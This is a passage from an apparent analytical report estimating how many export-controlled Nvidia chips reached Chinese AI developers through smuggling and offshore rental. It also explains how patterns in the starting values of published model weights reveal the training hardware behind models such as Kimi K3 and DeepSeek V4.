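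The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, or 120,000 chips a year. Some buyers instead import chips through their own front companies. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through the sellers that journalists can find, so it scales the total up, in this example to 146,000. The simulation tends to give higher totals because a few very large sellers raise the average well above the midpoint.

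The total therefore depends heavily on the number of large sellers. Epoch AI took its range for chips per seller from Grunewald and Fist, whose collection of news reports suggested an average of about 200 a year. At that rate, 75 sellers would move 15,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist made this average the bottom of their range because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. They acknowledged that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, but the most professional smugglers may also be the best at avoiding journalists.

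Allen's testimony supports the idea that some sellers are large. He told the committee that The Information had interviewed people in eight H100 smuggling networks, and that there was evidence each had made deals worth more than $100 million. One broker's order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, each network had sold at least 2,000 chips. The evidence from these eight networks does not show how much other sellers were selling.

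Epoch AI also had to decide how closely the sellers' volumes move together. Treating them as independent would make the total look far too certain, because highs and lows would largely cancel out across 75 sellers, while giving every seller the same volume would make the range unrealistically wide. Epoch AI's model includes both market-wide swings and differences between sellers. For April to July 2025, it also raises the limit on a seller's volume, because the Financial Times had reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

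This half of the model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### The combined estimate

Epoch AI combined the two halves into an estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. The median estimate for the number of chips is 466,000, with a 90% interval of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Some press reports cite this work for a figure of two million smuggled chips, which is almost twice the upper end of Epoch AI's interval.

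The combined median is closer to the resale estimate of 700,000, although Epoch AI gave more weight to diversion. This is because Epoch AI averaged the random draws instead of the two medians. For example, if two independent estimates are each equally likely to be 300,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million, both have a median of 500,000. The nine possible averages, in thousands, are 300, 400, 400, 500, 900, 900, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,500, so the median of the averages is 900,000. The effect in Epoch AI's model is much smaller, but it also occurs because one very high draw is enough to make the average high.

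Averaging also narrowed the interval, raising its lower end to 290,000, which is higher than the lower end of either half. This is only justified if the errors in the two halves are largely independent, so that they often offset each other. But five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale cases, and much of the information about both comes from the same journalists, which makes the lower end less reliable.

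Even the lower end, 290,000 H100e, would supply 29 clusters that could each pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about twelve weeks. However, many smuggled chips probably went to small buyers. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s would need almost eight years to pre-train such a model. A developer training a large model on smuggled chips would have needed a supplier on the scale alleged in the Supermicro case, or many smaller deliveries to the same data centre.

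### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adopted their figure and added a simulation for 2025. The table shows the medians from Epoch AI's comparison of these estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
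| 2024, chips | Grunewald and Fist: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | Grunewald and Fist: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different mixes of chips. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist assume that about two thirds of the chips were H100s or H200s and most of the rest A100s, while Epoch AI puts the share of H100s and H200s at 83%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk's numbers imply a Blackwell share of about 30%. This difference in share accounts for a little under half of the gap between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's H100-equivalent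 estimates for 2025, and the rest comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count.

ChinaTalk's cumulative total is 452,000 H100e. ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100, although Grunewald and Fist's model included many A100s. Using Epoch AI's conversion for the same chips would lower the total to about 415,000 H100e.

Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and pass them on to sellers in China. In the other, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them to China. They gave a 75% chance that only the shell companies mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong. The largest allegations since then look more like the cloud route. For example, the chips missing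 from Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed were 37% of Megaspeed's purchases, just below the 40% minimum assumed for that route.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 advertisements for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server advertisement and 400 per card advertisement. Applying those averages to all the advertisements gives a total of almost 100,000 chips. This seems to support their estimate, but some of the advertisements were probably fake, several sellers may have offered the same chips, and large deals rarely start with a public listing. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

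These estimates have changed a lot as new reports have come in. In October 2023, Fist and Grunewald (CNAS 2023) guessed that hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. They also gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. Their later median for 2024 was eleven times that number. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, and another large case could do the same.

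Epoch AI notes that each median lies well within the others' intervals. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because they share so much:

- ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is Grunewald and Fist's figure.
- Epoch AI's resale model uses Grunewald and Fist's ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and the chips per seller.
- All three rely on the same few press investigations from the summer of 2024.
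- Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both drew on the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times investigation for 2025.

If many of the 70 sellers on the journalists' list had nothing to sell, all the estimates for 2024 would be too high. Epoch AI's diversion cases depend least on that list, but the half of its estimate based on them depends on the detection rate.

### Trade between Malaysia and China

Customs data provide a check that does not depend on journalists or an assumed detection rate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* credits Juniewicz with both this comparison and the smuggling model, but they use different data.

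Smuggling would explain why the gap runs in this direction. Smugglers have good reason to hide a shipment when it leaves Malaysia, which has required a permit since 2025 and where US investigators may ask about it. They have less need to deceive Chinese customs, since selling restricted chips is not illegal in China. The servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026 were falsely described as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Such a shipment would be missing from Malaysia's server exports but could still appear in China's server imports.

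Gaps like this also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a Hong Kong company that ships it on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks there in 2023, and that Supermicro's new capacity is up to 5,000 racks a month. Servers with H20 chips, which were legal to sell to China until April 2025, could have taken this route. This explanation would be much more plausible if Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong exceeded Hong Kong's own needs by around $3 billion.

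Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may also be missing from a country's export statistics. The two countries may classify the same machine differently, too. Tom's Hardware points out that customs codes do not separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Freight costs and shipments that arrive in the following year create smaller differences, but they could hardly make one country's figure more than six times the other's.

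Even if smuggling explained the whole $3.2 billion gap, the gap would account for only 13% to 32% of Epoch AI's combined median estimate. The manufacturers' prices in Epoch AI's case list range from about $15,000 per H100e for the Megaspeed chips to $37,500 for one smaller reseller's chips, so $3.2 billion would buy between 85,000 and 210,000 H100e. The rest would have had to come through other countries or under other descriptions.

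Malaysia's imports grew even faster than this trade. It imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than the $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese data in TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). But companies were also building large data centres in Malaysia, and some buyers may have hurried to get chips before a US rule due to take effect that May, so the surge does not show how many chips later left the country. The Malaysian government may not know the number. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that the minister Johari Abdul Ghani said in December 2026 that the authorities lacked proper records of the country's chip customers.

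### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia long claimed that there was "no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware, but Jensen Huang has since dropped that claim. Nvidia has also argued that illicit trade would be a burden on its business. That may be true, but Nvidia could still fail to notice such trade.

Nvidia's statement that it has located substantially all of Megaspeed's chips is a more serious challenge to Epoch AI's model, because Megaspeed is the second-largest case on the list. Removing Megaspeed would lower the diversion estimate by almost 30% in the simplified calculation but would not affect the resale estimate, which comes from sellers in China.

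Nvidia argues that data centres built with smuggled chips are inefficient, which would make the chips less useful but would not change how many arrived. ChinaTalk also doubts how useful the chips are, because Nvidia would not repair such a cluster and it is unclear how well other engineers could. All three estimates count chips that entered China, so they overstate the available computing power if many have since failed.

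### Smuggling in 2026

Grunewald and Fist's estimate covers only 2024 and the other two stop at the end of 2025, so all three leave out most of the months when Moonshot and DeepSeek were preparing their 2026 models. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, it would have added about 440,000 H100e by the end of November 2026, bringing the total to 1.1 million. At half that rate, the total would have been about 880,000.

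Epoch AI did not predict whether smuggling would rise or fall, but thought that the disruption of several large operations might reduce it and that looser US rules might weaken the incentive. In practice, relatively few H200s reached mainland China under the new licences. In November 2026, Grunewald concluded that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This estimate is more recent than the others, but it combines the two sources, so it does not show how many chips smugglers brought in during 2026.

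## Records of Nvidia chips rented outside China

Grunewald's estimate counts smuggled chips together with chips outside China that Chinese developers use remotely. In a typical rental, a company in Malaysia or Indonesia buys Nvidia servers, installs them in a local data centre and rents them to a customer in Beijing or Shanghai. Such rentals were generally lawful until November 2026, so the evidence for them comes mostly from contracts, company disclosures and remarks to investors.

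### How a developer trains a model from another country

The company that owns the servers often rents space from a data-centre operator, which supplies the building, power and cooling. The Chinese developer leases the servers for months or years, sometimes through a broker or a local subsidiary. Its engineers log in from China to start and monitor training, which needs very little network traffic. The chips exchange their results inside the building, so training doesn't slow down when the engineers are thousands of kilometres away.

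The training data has to reach the data centre, and the finished model has to come back. At four bytes per token, 35 trillion tokens of text take up 140 terabytes, which takes 13 days to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, so the same connection could carry the finished model to China in about three hours.

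Some companies carry the data by hand. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Sending that much data would take a week at one gigabit per second, or more than ten weeks at 100 megabits per second. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

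At eight chips per server, the company had about 2,400 chips. If these were comparable to H800s, the company could have repeated the training of DeepSeek's V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, in about seven weeks. The Journal did not name the company, so nobody can match the servers to a model.

### Why US rules allowed it

Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", according to The Straits Times. This was broadly right, although since 2023 Chinese-owned companies had also needed a licence to buy the chips for their own data centres abroad.

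The legal basis for renting predated the chip controls. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of a calculation, and the hardware does not move.

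In May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Blacklists were less effective against rental than against purchases. The speech-technology company iFlytek was barred from buying A100s but could still rent access to them through third parties, according to Financial Times reporting cited in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*.

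The ownership test can be hard to apply. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented it Nvidia chips, and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. Such a lender carries some of an owner's risk and might end up with the servers if the borrower fails. But Megaspeed had no official Chinese parent, so Alibaba was formally only a customer.

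### Attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration included limited restrictions on cloud access in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration suspended the rule before it took effect (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled hardware through the internet or cloud services.

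Industry groups and some foreign governments oppose such a broad power, while some supporters want the Senate's version to go further. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the bill's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026.

Two other measures were weaker. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). The January 2026 licensing rule for the H200 requires recipients to screen their customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register). That condition applies to licensed chips sent to China, so it did not cover a Malaysian company renting out H100s.

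BIS did not wait for Congress. Its rule of 19 November 2026 restricts the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, but does not treat cloud computing itself as an export. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers later changes of use, so an owner who bought chips for local customers may need a licence before renting them to a Chinese customer.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 330 B200s. A developer can't avoid it by spreading a training run over several buildings, because the rule counts linked data centres that share work as a single system. Thirty separate sites with 300 B200s each could stay below the threshold, but they could not pre-train a large model together without a network between them. They could still run finished models or generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning.

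The rule's effect on older contracts is less certain. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals as "contestable", and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Chips already in Malaysia will keep working whatever BIS decides, so its main leverage over the owners is that they will want to buy more chips.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

The largest Chinese internet companies have used overseas data centres for years to serve customers outside China, so a large lease of chips there doesn't prove that they train models on them. In November 2025, however, the Financial Times reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that the practice had grown since the United States restricted the H20 that April. It described DeepSeek as an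 exception because the company had built up its own stock of Nvidia chips.

Press reports give chip numbers for several leases. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had obtained access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Japan through the cloud company Datasection. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips bought by the Indonesian telecom company Indosat.

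The last column of the table shows how long each group would need to pre-train a model like Kimi K3 at 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision. These times assume that the Malaysian servers in the hard-drive case held H100s and that Tencent had all 15,000 chips.

| Customer | Location | Chips | Time to pre-train Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) | 10 days |
| Tencent | Japan | up to 15,000 | 25 days |
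| Unnamed company with hard drives | Malaysia | 2,400 | 1 year |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 5 months |

The leases of ByteDance and Tencent were large enough for any Chinese training run whose compute is known. Datasection is listed on the Tokyo stock exchange and must disclose large purchases and contracts to its investors, which makes its chip numbers more reliable than most. But Tencent rented through a third party, and a newspaper later identified Tencent as the main user. A researcher who searched only for filings that mention Tencent would probably have missed the deal.

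The clearest confirmation that Chinese companies train on rented chips came from Tencent. On an earnings call in November 2026, its president, Martin Lau, said the new US rule on overseas data centres "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models (ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026)). The rule could hardly delay Tencent's training if the company used those data centres only to serve foreign customers. Tencent had little reason to exaggerate a problem that could worry its shareholders, although it might have wanted to explain future delays in advance.

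Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences. The warning confirms that part of Alibaba's overseas business depends on US rules, but not that Alibaba trained a particular Qwen model abroad.

### Moonshot AI

The claims about Moonshot matter most for explaining Kimi K3. They involve chips in several places, and only some of them concern offshore rental.

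| Reported source | Size | Location | Evidence or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 servers | not stated | Thailand | White House accusation, July 2026 |
| Cluster provided by Alibaba | about 20,000 Nvidia chips | unclear | press report, August 2026 |
| Servers owned by a drone distributor | 32 B300 servers | China | financing filings, which Moonshot disputes |
| European cloud companies | not stated | Europe | Moonshot reportedly seeking access, November 2026 |
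| Blackwell chips in a data centre | $150 million | Indonesia | deal reportedly dropped, November 2026 |

Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, wrote on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had obtained servers with GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his post and reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation.

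Kratsios alleged both that Moonshot acquired GB300 servers and that it used GB300s in Thailand, and he presented both as ways around US export controls. A company based in China needed a licence to buy GB300s anywhere in the world, so if Moonshot acquired servers without one, somebody probably broke the law. But Moonshot could generally rent GB300s in Thailand lawfully in July 2026 if they were owned by a company without a Chinese parent. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the two, describing the government's claim as one of buying Blackwell systems and renting time on foreign clouds.

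The quoted statement is also qualified with "likely". The US government may have good intelligence about where Moonshot's servers were but still have to infer what Moonshot did with them. The statement also gives no dates or number of chips. A few hundred GB300s could have helped with experiments or post-training, but pre-training K3 in five weeks would have taken almost 10,000.

On 3 August 2026, 财闻's *据报月之暗面与阿里达成2万张英伟达芯片协议 阿里巴巴-W早盘涨超7%* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba, one of its main investors, to use a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Alibaba's shares rose by more than 7% that morning. This is the most useful of the claims because it includes a number, and the number is about right for a developer of Moonshot's size. How long K3's pre-training would have taken depends on the type of chip:

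| If all 20,000 chips were | Time to pre-train K3 |
|---|---|
| H20s | 41 weeks |
| A100s | 19 weeks |
| H100s or H800s | 6 weeks |
| B200s | under 3 weeks |

If developing K3, including the experiments before the final run, took between 1×10²⁶ and 2×10²⁶ FLOP, it would have taken 6 to 13 months on 20,000 H100s or H800s, or 3 to 6 months on 20,000 B200s. The Alibaba cluster could have supplied most of that computing power, provided Moonshot had access to it well before the agreement became public. Bloomberg reported the agreement less than three weeks after K3's release.

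An agreement with Alibaba doesn't show where the chips were. Alibaba rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, but it also runs data centres in China and could legally have equipped them with A100s until 2022, A800s and H800s until October 2023, and H20s until April 2025. If Moonshot's cluster consisted of such chips, it could have trained K3 without smuggling or offshore rental. B200s in China would suggest smuggling, while B200s in Malaysia would suggest rental.

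Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, puts the number of these servers at 32. At eight chips per server, those 256 B300s would need about four years to pre-train K3. Even if the disputed filings are accurate, the servers can explain only a small part of Moonshot's work.

Moonshot still wanted Nvidia hardware after K3. In July 2026 it was seeking more Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a model that would be significantly larger than K3 (Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). By early November it was reportedly looking for chips from neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) in Europe, where American law still allowed cloud companies to serve Chinese customers (Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

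After BIS announced its rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia (The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the deal would have bought 37.5 million chip-hours, or about 4,300 chips for a year. That is four times what K3's pre-training would take on B200s. The deal came too late to explain K3, but it suggests that Moonshot regarded overseas rental as a normal way to get training capacity. Its withdrawal also suggests that the rule immediately affected at least one leading developer.

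### Estimating the total

Analysts can add up known leases, but most private contracts never become public. In the reports above, ByteDance, Tencent and INF Tech account for about 53,000 Blackwells, or roughly 120,000 H100e. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed found another 86,000 chips in data centres. Epoch AI's figures imply an average of 2.2 H100e per missing chip. If the chips found in the audit were the same mix, they would add about 190,000 H100e. The total would then be around 310,000 H100e, a little less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

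This total could be too high or too low. ByteDance's and Tencent's providers may not have installed all the chips, and some of Megaspeed's customers may not have been Chinese. But the total leaves out Alibaba's leases from other companies, any chips Moonshot used in Thailand and every contract that journalists haven't found.

Analysts can also estimate the number of rented chips from data centres' electricity use. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt data centre can run about 70,000 of them. Satellite images and planning documents can reveal a site's size, and utilities may disclose its power supply. The share that Chinese customers use is the least certain part of the estimate. If an analyst knows that a region has 500 megawatts of AI data centres, but only that Chinese companies rent between a fifth and three fifths of that capacity,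 the estimate ranges from 70,000 to 210,000 H100s.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, ABC News reports. The forecast predates the new rule. The rented share will probably be far lower if data-centre owners comply with the rule and BIS refuses most licences, but it could fall much less if owners move Chinese customers to countries where BIS has less information about who uses the chips.

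### Neither domestic progress nor smuggling

Rental fits neither of the usual explanations for the scale of Chinese AI training. ByteDance can train a model in Malaysia without using Chinese-made chips, breaking an export rule or bringing a chip into China. Better customs checks would not have stopped the engineers with the hard drives, because they were carrying data rather than chips.

Renting can still be hard to distinguish from smuggling in practice. A Chinese customer might rent a server in a Malaysian data centre for several months before someone ships it to Shenzhen. Singapore's government suspects that servers exported to Malaysia through Singapore may have gone on elsewhere, and Malaysia is also investigating possible re-exports (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). An analyst who included such a server in both rental and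 smuggling totals would count its computing power twice.

To connect a lease with a particular model, an investigator would need the data centre's job logs, which record when a program ran and on how many chips, or testimony from the engineers who ran it. Even if a lease named Moonshot and covered the months before K3's release, Moonshot could have used the chips to pre-train K3, to test ideas for it or to serve users of its older models.

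## Traces of the training hardware in published model weights

Outsiders may be able to find out which chips a developer used without seeing a data centre's job logs, provided the developer has published the model's weights (its parameters), some of which keep a trace of the chip that generated their starting values. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a non-profit research group, used this trace in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026. He found that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and the financial technology company Ant Group had started on Blackwell chips. US officials and journalists had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using such chips, but had published no technical evidence.

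### How a chip leaves a pattern in the weights

Every weight needs a starting value before training begins, and developers normally use random numbers. A computer produces them with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns one number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series, so engineers can repeat an experiment exactly.

PyTorch, a widely used software library for building and training models, divides this work among threads, small tasks that the chip runs in parallel. Each thread has its own series of numbers, which depends on the seed and the thread's position in the order. The first thread fills the first place in a table of weights, the second fills the second, and so on. After the last thread has filled a place, the first thread fills the next one with the next number in its series.

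Suppose one chip has three threads (A, B and C) and another has four (A to D). Each fills a row of twelve places with numbers generated from the same seed. A2 means the second number in thread A's series.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |

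The rows agree in the first three places and differ in the other nine. Someone who knows the seed can calculate both rows and compare them with the finished model. Even if training has overwritten ten of the twelve places, the remaining two can be enough to tell which row was used. If places 4 and 9 still contain A2 and C3, the chip had three threads, because with four they would contain D1 and A3.

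On an Nvidia chip, the number of threads depends on how many streaming multiprocessors (SMs) it has. These are the chip's parallel processing units. PyTorch's code looks up the number of SMs when the program runs and launches as many threads as they can hold. On the chips in question, that is 2,048 per SM:

threads = 2,048 × number of SMs

The table gives the thread counts from Owen (2026), *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, which explains the study. The last column shows which thread fills the millionth place.

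| Chips | SMs | Threads | Thread that fills place 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | 188,992 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 90,688 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 66,112 |

The method doesn't work on small tables of weights. If a table has fewer entries than the chip has threads, PyTorch launches only as many threads as it needs, and every chip in the list produces the same values. The method also can't distinguish between chips with the same number of SMs. The H100, which was never legal to sell to China, leaves the same pattern as the H800, which was legal to sell there until October 2023. The H20 has only 78 SMs, so it should leave a different pattern.

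### Recovering the pattern after training

Training changes most of a language model's weights but leaves some almost unchanged. The model has a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and training on a text mainly adjusts the rows for tokens that appear in that text. Developers usually reserve some tokens for later use. If these never appear in the training text, their rows can stay almost exactly at their starting values.

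*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) confirms that the seed can be recovered from unchanged weights. In one example, each of 833 unchanged weights revealed 24 bits of the random number that produced it. That gave almost 20,000 equations, enough to solve for the generator's entire internal state and then for the seed. The example used a different generator from Philox, which PyTorch uses on Nvidia chips, but the principle is the same.

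The weights that training did change are only weakly correlated with their starting values, but a researcher can detect the correlation by comparing many weights at once. Two unrelated sets of n numbers typically have a chance correlation of about 1/√n, which is 0.01% for 100 million weights. If the trained weights still have a 1% correlation with the starting values that a candidate seed and thread count would produce, that is 100 times the typical chance correlation, or 100 sigma.

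DePue did not know the seeds, so he tested about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts. This is a tiny fraction of the possibilities, since PyTorch accepts about 18 quintillion seeds. The search therefore depends on developers choosing ordinary seeds such as 42 or 1234, as many do. Later investigators may need less guesswork, because *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) describes practical, low-cost attacks on Philox.

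Trying so many combinations makes false matches more likely, just as someone is more likely to toss twenty heads in a row if a million people try. Unemployment Labs estimates that the best accidental match among 6 trillion attempts would reach about 8 sigma, which is slightly cautious because a normal distribution gives a little over 7. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test in the study reached 20 sigma.

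DePue also set some weights aside during the search, then tested the best seed and thread count on them without further adjustment. A combination that had matched the first group by luck would almost certainly have failed on the second, so chance is a very poor explanation for the results. A more realistic danger is that other hardware leaves the same pattern, or that the method makes a systematic mistake.

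### Tests on known models and real chips

For 24 models, the developers had publicly named the hardware, and the method's results matched every time. This doesn't prove that the method is always right, since one that misread 12% of models would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right. The 24 models also had to contain a readable trace, so the result is little evidence of how often the method finds nothing. The most relevant of them is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, because its technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. Its weights point to 152 SMs, which matches the GB200.

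DePue then recreated some of the starting values on real chips. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, reports that a B300 running standard PyTorch reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, with a correlation above 0.99. Every bit matched in 445 of those rows. An H100 could not reproduce the values. Only 13 rows survived in Kimi K3, and a GB200 reproduced all of them.

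These tests are stronger evidence than the calculation alone, since a mistake in DePue's model of PyTorch would probably have shown up on the real chips. But he ran them for only two of the six models, so the identification of the other four depends on the statistical match.

The only alternative Unemployment Labs identified is AMD's MI300X, which normally has 304 processing units. An operator can restrict it to 148 or 152, and it then produces the same layouts as a Blackwell chip. Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results for one calculation, so DePue checked 377 values in V4-Flash where the results would differ. Owen reports that the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

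The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. An AMD cluster could have produced their patterns only if the developer had set up the whole cluster in an unusual way, which Unemployment Labs considers very unlikely. Even then, the cluster would be restricted foreign hardware and not a sign of progress by Chinese chipmakers, because US rules also restrict exports of AMD's MI300X to China.

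### Results for the Chinese models

The table lists the four companies whose newest models started on Blackwell, with release dates from the study. V4-Pro's date fits SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, which records a first measurement of the model on 25 April 2026.

| Developer | Model | Release | Chip that generated the starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 2024 | Hopper |
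| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Hopper |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Hopper |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | Hopper |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
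| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | Hopper |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

DeepSeek and Moonshot had said they used H800s for V3, K2 and K2.5, but the method confirms only that these models started on a Hopper chip with 132 SMs.

The six Blackwell models probably represent only five pre-training runs, because K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training. Moonshot also published Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3. Most of it comes from the older Hopper weights, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot therefore seems to have had some Blackwell chips of one kind while it was still building on its older models, and to have used another kind for K3.

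This difference helps evaluate the claims about where Moonshot got its hardware. The White House accused the company of using GB300s in Thailand, and K3's 152-SM pattern matches a GB300. The disputed financing filings describe B300 servers inside China, which would have left the 148-SM pattern. If the filings are right, those servers could have been involved in K2.7-Code, but they probably did not generate K3's first weights. K3's pattern also makes it less likely that Moonshot trained the model entirely on A800s, H800s or H20s that Alibaba had bought while they were legal.

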